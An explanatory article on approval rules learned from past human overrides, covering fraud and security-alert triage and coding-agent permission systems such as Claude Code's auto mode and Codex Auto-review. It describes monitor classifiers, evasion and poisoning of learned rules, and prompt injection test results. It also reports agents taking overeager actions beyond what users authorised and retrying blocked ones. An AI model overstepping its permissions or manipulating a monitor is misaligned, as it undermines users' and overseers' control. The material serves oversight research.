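# Automated approval rules learned from past human overrides, and how they are exploited

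## How a system learns to stop asking for human review

Many organisations run software that holds a request, an alert or an action until a person has looked at it. A bank's software may hold an unusual payment, and a coding agent (a language model that runs commands on a programmer's computer) may ask before it deletes files. Most of these cases turn out to be harmless, and people let them through, often with the same few clicks many times a week. A learned skip rule is a rule or model, derived from past human decisions, that determines which new cases no longer go to a person.

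A flag is a system's decision to hold a case for human review. An override is a human decision that reverses the flag, most often by letting the case through. The recorded outcome of a review (approve, reject, dismiss, escalate) is its disposition. The pressure to skip reviews comes partly from their cost and partly from approval fatigue, which means that reviewers become less attentive when they face many requests that are nearly all harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, accept 93% of its permission prompts.

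### An invented refunds desk

In an invented example, software at an online shop's refunds desk flags 10,000 refund requests a month, and a reviewer looks at each one. Of these, 200 are fraudulent, and reviewers recognise and reject 160. The reviewer catch rate, r, is the probability that a person who reviews a harmful case recognises it, which here is 160/200 = 0.8. The other 40 fraudulent requests are logged as approvals. If reviewers never reject an honest request, the month's log holds 9,840 approvals and 160 rejections, an approval rate of 98.4%.

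To shorten the queue, the manager decides that the desk will skip review for any segment in which reviewers approved at least 99.5% of past requests. A segment is a group of requests that share some recorded features, such as claims under £20 from long-standing customers. The desk's overall approval rate is below 99.5%, so segments can qualify only if the 160 rejections are spread unevenly across them. A segment with 2,000 past requests qualifies if reviewers rejected no more than ten of them.

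### From dispositions to a rule

When the software at the refunds desk flags a request, a reviewer approves or rejects it, and the software logs the decision with the case data it already holds, such as the amount and the age of the account. Periodically, a person or a scheduled program fits a rule to the log. The rule estimates the probability p(x) that a reviewer would approve a new request x. If p(x) reaches a confidence threshold t, the refund goes out without review. Otherwise, the request joins the queue, and the reviewer's decision on it feeds the next fitting. At the refunds desk, p(x) is the past approval rate of the segment to which x belongs, and t is 0.995.

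The system estimates what a reviewer would do, not whether the case is harmless. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system trained on decisions from a large company's security operations centre, the team that watches the company's networks for intrusions. Its labels are the analysts' daily conclusions to dismiss or escalate. Chen, Long and Wang acknowledge that these labels reflect the company's own priorities and tolerance for risk, not a universal ground truth.

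Raising the confidence threshold makes the rule more accurate but reduces its coverage, the share of cases it can handle alone. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this tradeoff in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by telling it whether it could share a piece of their data with a particular tool. Participants could answer "always" or "never", or decide only the current case and have the assistant ask again next time. The researchers then tested a model on 7,563 of the "always" and "never" answers. When the model had to decide every request, it matched the person's own choice 85.1% of the time. With a confidence threshold of 0.91, it matched 94.4% of the time, but only 25.9% of requests met the threshold, and the rest would have gone back to the user.

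How strict a given threshold is depends on how rare harm is. A 99.5% threshold is strict at the refunds desk, where 2% of requests are fraudulent, but it might not be strict at all in a security operations centre. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a measurement from one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. If analysts there dismissed nearly everything else, a 99.5% rule would close every alert, even without sorting them into segments.

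Approval rates are also less reliable in small segments. If reviewers approved all 30 past requests in a segment, the true rejection rate could still be several per cent. To rule out a rejection rate above 0.5% with 95% confidence, the desk would need about 600 past requests in the segment with no rejections, because 0.995 to the power 600 is roughly 0.05.

The cycle then repeats because more history improves predictions and because the right answer changes. Wu and colleagues' model reached 66.9% accuracy with no record of a user's decisions, and adding the decisions from one to four queries raised that by 10.8 points. Chen and colleagues give the example of an indicator of compromise, such as an internet address known from earlier attacks, that analysts used to escalate. Once the company's firewall blocks it, analysts should dismiss the same alert. Chen and colleagues therefore rebuild their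 rule from the latest window of dispositions, instead of adding to the old one, when spot checks of automatically closed alerts find a missed threat or when accuracy falls by a statistically significant amount. Without spot checks, the log gains decisions only on cases that people still review, a problem called selective labels.

### Forms of the rule

The simplest learned skip rule is an allow list. Before Claude Code runs a project's tests, it shows the command and offers three options: yes, no, and "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, the third option writes a rule to a settings file. The test command then runs without a prompt in every later session in the same code repository, with any arguments after it, so one override can cover many commands. Approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

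An allow list can also come from a longer record. Anthropic's *Commands*, a reference page for Claude Code, lists a function that scans transcripts of past sessions for common read-only operations and adds them to the list. Masaoka (2026) tested it in *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve*. The function counts operations in up to 50 recent sessions, keeps those that appear at least three times and proposes the 20 most frequent. In this test it went through 565 shell commands and 52 calls to external tools, and added four entries, all for looking up documentation. It left out anything that could change files or run arbitrary code, however often it appeared. Three appearances is far fewer than the 600 clean cases that the refunds desk would need, but the low threshold is tolerable because the function is restricted to read-only operations, and that restriction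 isn't learned from the user's history.

A classifier estimates the probability of approval from many features at once, so it can handle combinations that nobody has listed. Ndichu and colleagues describe the usual version in security work, a model trained on analysts' triage decisions. Its inputs include the alert's type, severity and timing, the importance of the machine involved and how analysts treated earlier alerts. Such models often combine many decision trees. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) presents a system that imitates analysts' actions to close benign alerts and escalate critical ones, according to *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025). Wu and colleagues tested a less conventional approach, in which a language model receives in its prompt a user's past decisions and predictions drawn from users who decided similarly,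 then returns a verdict with a confidence score.

A language-model agent can also follow a rule written in prose. In REFINE, the rule is a document that Chen and colleagues call a skill, with sections for core principles, triage strategy, lessons from experience and edge cases. The agent reads it along with each alert and suggests dismissal or escalation. A language model first drafts the skill by summarising 100 past alerts and what analysts did with them. The agent then applies the draft to small batches of those alerts, and a model revises it based on the agent's errors. Finished skills are about 4,100 to 7,600 tokens (word fragments) long, short enough for staff to read and correct. ACE, a rival method that keeps adding rules to a playbook, produced playbooks of 18,000 to 58,000 tokens on the same kinds of alert, which Chen and colleagues consider hard to audit. REFINE's agent answers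 only "dismiss" or "escalate", so there is no probability to compare with a threshold. To be cautious, REFINE instead keeps a version of the skill only if the agent, using it, escalates every past alert that the analysts escalated. If no version passes, all alerts go to people.

Each of these is a learned skip rule because it would be different if reviewers had decided past cases differently. A hand-written rule does not depend on past decisions in this way. Claude Code also accepts hand-written rules. A team can list commands to refuse, commands that always need a prompt, and commands to allow, and the software applies the lists in that order. A hand-written permission may be identical to one saved by clicking "don't ask again", so the settings file alone does not show which permissions were learned.

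Some systems use a model that judges risk without looking at past approvals. In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic describes it, a language model checks potentially damaging actions against more than twenty rules on what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, and checks whether the user's own request authorised the action. In practice, though, products combine this kind of check with saved approvals. Narrow allow rules saved from earlier clicks still let a command through before the model checks it, but auto mode drops the broadest ones, such as blanket permission to run Python scripts.

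### Two errors and their price

A skip rule can fail by sending a harmless case to a person, which is a needless review, or by letting a harmful case through unreviewed. Before any automation, 9,800 of the refunds desk's 10,000 monthly reviews are needless. Each one takes a few minutes and doesn't change the outcome. Chen and colleagues point out that a missed intrusion may leave an attacker active inside the network, and Ndichu and colleagues call the potential damage unbounded. A needless review also produces a disposition that can be used the next time the rule is fitted, whereas an unreviewed harmful case looks like any other approval in the log unless an audit or a complaint exposes it.

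At the refunds desk, let c be the cost of one review, L the loss from one fraudulent refund, p the share of requests in a segment that are fraudulent, and r the share of those that reviewers catch. Reviewing a request then prevents an average loss of r × p × L, so review pays when rpL > c. Because the reviewers reject only fraud, rp is the share of requests they reject, which can be read directly from the log. In a segment exactly at the 99.5% approval bar, that share is 0.005, so review pays when L > c/0.005, or 200c. Whoever chose the bar also set this ratio, whether or not they realised it. If a review costs £2, skipping it in such a segment is cheaper as long as the average fraudulent refund costs the shop less than £400.

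Designers of security filters tend instead to limit the share of malicious alerts that the filter may suppress. Ndichu and colleagues describe the aim as suppressing as many alerts as possible within that limit, which is typically below 2% in production systems. Chen and colleagues set the limit at zero for the alerts from which their system learns. They maximise accuracy subject to a recall of 1.0, where recall is the share of truly harmful cases that a system or a person stops or escalates. Accuracy alone does not distinguish wrongful approvals from wrongful refusals. The model that Wu and colleagues tested was 85.1% accurate but would have granted 15.2% of the requests that participants had refused.

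The refunds desk's exchange rate also assumes that fraud will stay as common once the reviews stop, but people who profit from fraud have reasons to attempt more of it. They can use evasion, which means shaping a harmful case so that an existing rule approves it, or poisoning, which means feeding a system cases or feedback that change what it learns.

Researchers and developers disagree about how far a system should rely on its reviewers' past decisions. Wu and colleagues, writing about permissions for AI agents, argue that it should learn from those decisions because people's choices are consistent enough to predict and nobody can answer every prompt. Others think it should judge each case by criteria independent of past approvals, as the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode does, because frequent approval does not prove that an action is safe. Chen and colleagues take a third view, that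 a system may learn from past decisions only under safety constraints that no number of approvals can relax.

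## The case for learning from past decisions

One reason to learn approval rules from reviewers' past decisions is that little of the reviewers' work changes any outcome. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes security analysts who process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction correspond to confirmed compromises. A real attack is easy to overlook among so many alerts. *CORTEX* cites the breach at Target, an American retailer that missed an intrusion even though a vendor's product had raised alerts.

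Supporters of learned skip rules therefore compare them with an overloaded reviewer, not a careful one with unlimited time. Reviewers at the refunds desk catch 160 of 200 frauds a month, a catch rate r of 0.8. Suppose a learned rule skips 6,000 of the 10,000 requests, and these contain a share s of the fraud. If the shorter queue raises the catch rate on the remaining requests to r′, the desk catches r′(1 − s) × 200 frauds. This is more than it catches by reviewing everything whenever r′ > r/(1 − s). If ten of the 200 frauds are among the skipped requests, s is 0.05, and reviewers need a catch rate of just over 0.84 to match the current total. A modest gain in attention would make up for the ten skipped frauds, and the desk would do 6,000 fewer reviews.

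Experts at the security company Sophos reasoned similarly about AACT, the alert-closing system that Turcotte and colleagues built. They accepted its error rate because analysts are more likely to mislabel alerts as the queue grows. Turcotte and colleagues report that Sophos notified customers of threats noticeably faster after deploying the system. They do not report whether analysts caught a larger share of attacks, so a rise in r′ is plausible but unmeasured.

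Imitation also requires decisions that follow a pattern. In security work, Turcotte and colleagues got reasonable results from a single, very crude predictor, the share of a category's alerts that analysts had investigated over the previous 30 days. Wu and colleagues found similar regularity in people's answers to an AI agent's requests for their data. For entertainment and smart-home tasks, about 85% of participants either granted every request or refused every request, compared with between 32% and 44% for shopping, finance and travel.

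Much of what reviewers know is hard to write down as policy. Some companies run scanners that constantly set off alerts on their own networks, so a category of alert that is nearly always noise there may deserve investigation at a quieter company. An outside provider such as Sophos watches many companies' networks, and its analysts often lack the context to tell which kind of company they are dealing with. A written policy that covered every customer's habits would be long and soon out of date. The log of analysts' past decisions already reflects those habits, and it takes no extra work to maintain because analysts add to it as they handle alerts.

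### Predicting what a user would allow

Wu and colleagues built their permission predictor on the observation that a person's answers tend to resemble both one another and other people's answers. Each participant in their study answered 20 permission questions drawn from eight domains, such as travel and finance. A typical question was whether a tax tool could have the participant's social security number. Every question came with a warning that the agent or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data.

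The researchers drew on each person's history through in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to the model itself. The prompt told OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, to act as a permission assistant. It described the user's age range, education, familiarity with AI and attitude to privacy. It also listed the user's past decisions, each with the original query, the tool, the type of data and the answer.

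To learn from other people's histories, they used collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's choices from those of people who chose similarly. Many film and shopping recommendations work this way. Their version represents every user and every request as a list of numbers. It links users to the requests they have answered, then repeatedly averages each list with information from the users or requests linked to it, so that users who answered alike end up with similar lists. It predicts an answer by multiplying the user's list and the request's list entry by entry and adding up the products. A total above a cutoff counts as a grant.

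Collaborative filtering cannot handle a type of data that no user has been asked about, but a language model can reason from the name of the data and the task. The language model has only a few answers from one person to go on, so the combined predictor adds the recommendations from collaborative filtering to its prompt as text. It adds only those in a confidence range where false grants and false refusals both stay below 5%, which covers 35% of requests. Including all the recommendations reduced accuracy.

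| Predictor | Accuracy, all requests | False grants, all requests | Accuracy above threshold | Coverage above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 83.3% | 16.7% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| In-context learning | 84.4% | 17.9% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Combined | 85.1% | 15.2% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

The false-grant rate here is the share of requests refused by participants that the predictor would have granted. Combining the methods helped only slightly when the predictor had to decide every request. Above a strict threshold, collaborative filtering alone was more accurate and could decide more requests, though only for familiar types of data.

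Of the 7,563 answers in the test, 5,244 were grants, so a baseline rule that granted everything would have matched participants 69.3% of the time. With no permission history, the combined predictor was slightly less accurate, at 66.9%. It was still safer, because it would have granted 30.6% of the requests that participants refused, while the rule would have granted all of them. A history of one to four queries cut that share to 25.4%, and the full history of four to 16 queries cut it to 15.2%.

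Raising the confidence threshold reduces errors but means more prompts for the user, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. When the combined predictor decides all 7,563 requests, it gets about 1,130 wrong, including about 350 false grants and 780 false refusals. With the threshold at 0.91, it decides about 1,960 requests, gets about 110 wrong, and leaves the other 5,600 to the user. That is between five and six extra prompts for each error avoided, because the predictor would have been right on about 82% of the requests it leaves to the user, compared with 94.4% of those it decides. Wu and colleagues suggest setting thresholds separately for each user or domain, which makes sense given how much people's wishes vary. Participants let the agent share their data permanently in 55.6% of entertainment cases but only 22.2% of finance cases.

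These figures cover only the easier part of the problem. Across all domains, participants answered "always" 33.8% of the time and "never" 10.7% of the time. In the remaining cases, more than half, they decided only the current request and wanted the agent to ask again. Wu and colleagues excluded those answers from the test, along with participants who answered "always" or "never" on fewer than five queries. The predictor's accuracy therefore applies only to requests that people were willing to let the agent handle without asking again. A deployed version would first have to recognise which requests those are.

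Results also varied widely between people. Accuracy averaged 97.6% for the fifth of users whom the system predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth whom it predicted worst. One participant readily shared data for smart-home, travel and health tasks but tended to refuse for social, finance and shopping tasks. The predictor was right about this person 49% of the time, no better than chance. Wu and colleagues suspect that it applied preferences from one group of domains to the other. It predicted grants everywhere when the history contained more of the permissive domains, and refusals when the history contained more of the restrictive ones.

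Other people's answers caused a different failure. Recommendations from collaborative filtering were correct 99.5% of the time for the best-predicted users and 89.5% of the time for the worst-predicted. The language model followed almost every correct recommendation, but it also tended to follow the incorrect ones, even though the user's own history was in the same prompt. People whose preferences differ from the crowd's are therefore more likely to receive the crowd's answer. Wu and colleagues expect a larger and more diverse pool of users to help, because more people would have close matches.

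### Adjusting a coding agent's autonomy

A permission predictor works best if people's preferences are stable. But *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that developers often discover how much supervision they want only after working with a coding agent for a while. In its survey of 21 software engineers, 13 were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review, yet 11 preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones. Preferences like these are hard to put in an instruction file in advance because they depend on the task, the file being worked on and how the agent has behaved so far.

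Hedwig is a coding agent that adjusts how often it stops for approval. It uses the developer's approvals and rejections to train a small statistical model, which it never includes in the language model's prompts. It turns corrections and explicit instructions into short text notes, which it adds to later prompts when they are relevant to the task.

The statistical model is a logistic regression. It describes each proposed action with 13 numbers, including the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, whether it touches security, and how often the developer approved or denied similar actions. Call these numbers x. The model multiplies each by a learned weight w, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

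score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w·x))

After each decision, Hedwig adjusts the weights in proportion to the gap between the score and the developer's decision, counting an approval as 1 and a denial as 0. If an action scored 0.6, an approval leaves a gap of 0.4 and raises the scores of similar actions, while a denial leaves a gap of 0.6 and lowers them by a larger amount. In the demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 ran silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also ran, but were listed in a summary for the developer to inspect afterwards. Only actions below 0.20 stopped the agent.

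Trust can build up in one part of a project but not another. Five approvals on a utility file make check-ins less likely there, while three denials on a file that defines a public interface increase scrutiny of it. If a developer approves at least 90% of actions, Hedwig infers a preference for fewer interruptions and stops asking for approval of low-risk plans. Developers can withdraw trust from one area, such as changes to the public interface, without erasing what else Hedwig has learned. They can also set hard constraints, such as a ban on writing to production settings. Hedwig enforces these before it consults the score, so approvals cannot weaken them.

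The text notes affect how the agent works as well as when it asks. In the first session of a two-session demonstration, the agent asked the developer which of two designs to use for a function. The developer chose one, gave some guidance on style and asked for fewer interruptions on low-risk internal changes. In the second session, on a related task, Hedwig put that guidance in the prompt. The agent did not ask about the design again, and check-ins fell from four to three.

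Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. They generated 20 decisions for each, replayed each set three times to train Hedwig, and gave it two small programming tasks with a total of 11 write operations. Hedwig checked in six times for the cautious developer and four times for the permissive one. A language model judge, given the developers' rules, decided that the cautious developer needed four check-ins and the permissive developer none. Hedwig made all four check-ins that the cautious developer needed, while Claude Code, given a written version of the same rules, made two.

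The difference between six and four shows that a different history can change the agent's behaviour without anybody editing a rule. The comparison with Claude Code is weaker evidence for learning. The two check-ins that Claude Code missed were for changes to function signatures, and its written rules explicitly required it to ask before making them. A fixed check in the software could have enforced that requirement without any learning. Hedwig keeps some fixed checks on changes to public interfaces, even for trusted developers, and these may account for some of its correct check-ins. They also help explain its four needless check-ins for the permissive developer.

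The learned weight on risky kinds of change is also puzzling. By the sign convention that Shukla and colleagues state, it moved towards approval for the cautious developer and towards check-ins for the permissive one, the opposite of what each developer's decisions should have produced. They ran each condition only once, and no real developer took part in the evaluation. They call the work a proof of concept, and it is best read as a design for learning from overrides, with little evidence yet on whether it would benefit developers.

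### Closing alerts at Sophos

AACT offers much stronger evidence that imitation can cut a real workload. Sophos monitors other companies' networks for a fee. Its analysts add alerts they consider real threats to an investigation, which goes to the customer with suggested remedies, and close the rest as benign. AACT estimates the probability that an analyst would add a new alert to an investigation, and closes the alert before anyone sees it if that probability is below a chosen threshold.

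Turcotte and colleagues built the system around what analysts did with similar alerts. For each category of alert, AACT calculates

investigation rate = alerts added to an investigation / alerts resolved

over the past day, week and month, both for the customer concerned and across all customers. It calculates the same rates for each user account, machine or program named in the alert and keeps the highest, so one recently suspicious account is enough to raise the whole alert's score. Other inputs record how often analysts finally labelled such alerts malicious, how long ago the category last appeared, and how far along a typical attack the detected behaviour would fall. A gradient-boosting classifier, which adds together many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, turns these inputs into a probability.

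AACT's classifier uses counts of analysts' recent decisions on alerts involving an internet address, rather than the address itself. An address may belong to an attacker one week and be harmless the next, so a model that had learned specific addresses would need retraining. AACT adds new decisions to its counts within five minutes, so its scores follow the analysts' behaviour without any change to the classifier.

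Over six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, roughly 1.9 million. Even at one minute each, reviewing the closed alerts would have taken analysts more than 31,000 hours. Earlier filters had already removed duplicates and applied fixed rules, so AACT was closing more than the most obvious noise.

Turcotte and colleagues report a false negative rate of 1.36%. Elsewhere in the paper, they use this term for the share of alerts deserving investigation that the system closed. To estimate the rate, Sophos sends analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed. The sample gives each category of alert equal representation, so common categories don't crowd out rare ones. A closure counts as wrong if people judge that the alert should have gone into an investigation. The paper does not give the sample size or a margin of error.

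They put the error rate at less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. In the six months of data used to develop the system, analysts investigated about 13% of alerts. If the same proportion held in live use, AACT would still have wrongly closed about 5,700 alerts in total. Most of these errors did not hide an attack completely, because the same attack usually set off other alerts that AACT passed on. In two cases nothing else reached the analysts, and Sophos learned of the attacks only afterwards.

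By the refunds desk's formula, with a miss rate of 1.36% (s = 0.0136), analysts need to become only about 1.4% better at recognising attacks in the remaining alerts for the system to catch more attacks overall. That improvement seems likely, because the closed alerts would have filled more than half the queue. REFINE allows no misses on the past alerts it learns from, whereas Sophos sets its threshold by the miss rate it is willing to accept.

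AACT missed the two attacks because it copied analysts' mistakes in labelling earlier alerts. Customers usually report such mistakes, so most labels are correct by the time Sophos retrains the classifier. The investigation rates leave no time for such corrections, because a wrong label starts to affect scores within minutes. Turcotte and colleagues propose giving more weight to experienced analysts and to judgements that several analysts have made independently.

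### Agreement with reviewers and harm avoided

A falling workload is a benefit that is easy to measure. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because in each of these systems the correct answer is whatever a person decided, or in Hedwig's case what a judge inferred that an invented person would want. In Wu and colleagues' study, a false grant is one that the participant would have refused. A grant that exposes the participant to fraud therefore counts as correct if the participant would have made it, and many would have. Ninety per cent of participants shared data that the task did not need in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw, so a predictor that matched them perfectly would overshare just as often.

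People may not endorse the answers that the system learns to reproduce. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) had a language model decide smartphone permission requests from a short statement of each user's preferences. When users disagreed with the model and were then shown its decision and reasons, they preferred its choice 49% of the time. All of those choices would have counted as errors if scored against the users' first answers. The researchers also found that strictly following a user's preferences could make outcomes less safe, because users tend to grant more access than apps need.

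At Sophos, the same problem could hide an attack from every measurement. Suppose analysts habitually mistake one kind of intrusion for scanner noise. AACT learns from their logged dismissals and closes the next alert of that kind. If that alert is in the audit sample, an analyst will probably dismiss it too, and the measured false negative rate will not change.

Turcotte and colleagues ran one test of AACT using labels that did not come from analysts. The Austrian Institute of Technology had staged attacks on eight test networks and recorded which of some 2.7 million alerts they caused. AACT removed 95% of the alerts from the queue and missed 9% of those linked to an attack. At the same reduction, a rule based only on each category's past rate of malicious alerts missed 12%. No analysts had reviewed these alerts, so the researchers simulated their decisions by giving AACT each alert's true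 label between one and 16 minutes after it appeared. The test therefore measures how well AACT performs when the analysts it learns from make no mistakes.

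## The case for judging by criteria independent of past approvals

An approval in a log shows that somebody clicked yes, not that they read the request or that the action was safe. Critics of rules that skip review based on past approvals therefore want a reviewer, human or machine, to judge each action by the damage it could do and by what the user asked for.

A high approval rate does not show whether reviewers are paying attention. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and reviewers never refuse a harmless one. Reviewers who catch every dangerous command approve 99.9% of requests, and those who catch none approve 100%. A learned rule with the refunds desk's 99.5% approval threshold would skip review in either case.

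### What people do with permission prompts

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about coding agents and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (respondents could pick more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and self-reports probably understate this. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests began to look alike. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines, and that a system should not take them alone as evidence that the user wants automatic approval in future. Hedwig roughly does take them as such evidence, since it checks in less as approvals accumulate.

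Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people click through prompts by reflex. The gap alone is weak evidence of this, because someone may reject a plan for being clumsy or incomplete, while most commands are harmless.

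The rules that users save are more worrying. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed whole programming languages such as Python, which permits nearly as much. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python". They argue that constant prompts harm security because frustrated users write such rules or turn the checks off.

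### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In auto mode, a language-model classifier makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode as a research preview for Team customers. It became the default for individual and Team subscribers in August 2026. By late November, according to Anthropic's documentation, new interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor started in auto mode on every plan.

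Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then approves actions that only read files and most edits inside the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it before deciding. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

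The classifier sees the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into a bad decision, and the output of earlier commands, because it may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic restored both, the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions, which go further than the user authorised. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

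The default list of blocked actions now has more than forty entries. They include deploying to production, merging code that no person has approved, and disabling a test that guards a security feature. Anthropic revises the list, but users' clicks don't change it. For example, an early version blocked pushing code directly to a repository's main branch, which the current version allows.

A few prohibitions are absolute, such as the one on sending private data outside the organisation. Users can lift most of the others by describing the exact action they want. In Anthropic's example, asking to "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a code repository, but asking to "clean up the repo" does not. Unlike a saved "don't ask again", permission normally covers only that one action, so the classifier blocks the next force-push unless the user has said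 the permission is standing.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user sees manual prompts again. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the prompted action. These limits, which users cannot change, are meant to stop an agent from repeatedly attempting something the user does not want. They offer less protection when nobody is present. In the original design, an unattended run ended when it reached a limit, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, the action stays blocked and Claude keeps working.

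The classifier's decisions also depend partly on past approvals. In an early test on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, it let 17% through, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to correct this, but every change did more harm than good.

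### How Codex's Auto-review decides

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex, its coding agent, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands, but cannot reach the network. It must request approval to go beyond those limits. Auto-review sends the request to a second Codex agent instead of the user.

This reviewer sees more than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a page in the Codex documentation, it reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant commands and their output, and the action that needs approval. It occasionally looks up missing facts. It can therefore check where the agent found the name of a file or job, which Anthropic's classifier often cannot, but it also reads the agent's own account of events. The reviewer blocks actions such as sending secrets to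 untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, weakening security settings and causing irreversible damage. It considers what the user requested, but company policy can forbid some actions even if the user approves them.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual mode would have interrupted the user 720 times.

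OpenAI also limits repeated attempts. Codex ends its current turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. A user can override a refusal, but the override covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer still reviews the retry.

If routine actions keep reaching the reviewer, OpenAI advises users to "fix the boundary first" rather than teach the reviewer to approve noisy requests. Suppose a team's agent asks many times a day to run the same test suite. Having seen these requests, someone on the team can write a rule that allows that exact command, or let the agent write to the one extra folder it needs. Either change grants one specific permission and leaves the reviewer's standards for other requests alone. A reviewer trained on hundreds of approved test runs might also become more lenient towards commands that merely resemble them.

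OpenAI's own evaluation of the reviewer partly relies on past approvals. Trębacz and colleagues measured usability on requests that OpenAI staff had approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. If a member of staff had carelessly approved a dangerous request, the reviewer would have scored worse for refusing it. They measured safety on artificial cases, because dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's ordinary traffic. The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of the main kinds of prompt injection, in which text planted in a file or web page redirects the agent. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and do not regard the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

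### Anthropic's comparison of people and classifier

The most direct evidence for independent criteria comes from a controlled test that Anthropic ran on its own product and published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the test and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and none of the dangerous commands ran.

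The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers also got worse as they worked, stopping about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110. The testers therefore caught only six of the classifier's 116 misses, or about 5%. Having equally inattentive people review every command the classifier allowed would have raised the overall catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

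The people in the comparison were clicking through prompts in somebody else's project, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. When Anthropic first described auto mode, it conceded that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends human review for risky changes to production systems. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from a different set of actions and an earlier version of the classifier.

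Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The results also may not hold for sessions that weren't flagged.

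A third set of results comes from Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, which tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against each of three Claude models. None of the attacks succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average with permission checks switched off, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. In the same evaluation, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Trajectory Labs had not tested a newer version of Auto-review that OpenAI released before Anthropic published the results.

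Even with these reservations, the controlled test is a serious problem for learning from approvals. Its testers approved 86.4% of clearly dangerous commands, and in a log those approvals would have looked like any others. The gap between the 13.6% they did not approve and 89% is too wide for modest differences in their motivation to explain.

### What general criteria miss

A general rule does not account for which unusual actions are normal in a particular company, whereas Sophos's system learns this from analysts' decisions. For example, Claude Code's classifier by default trusts only the current project folder and the code repositories already linked to it, so it blocks a developer from saving a file to the team's own cloud storage until someone has identified that storage as trusted.

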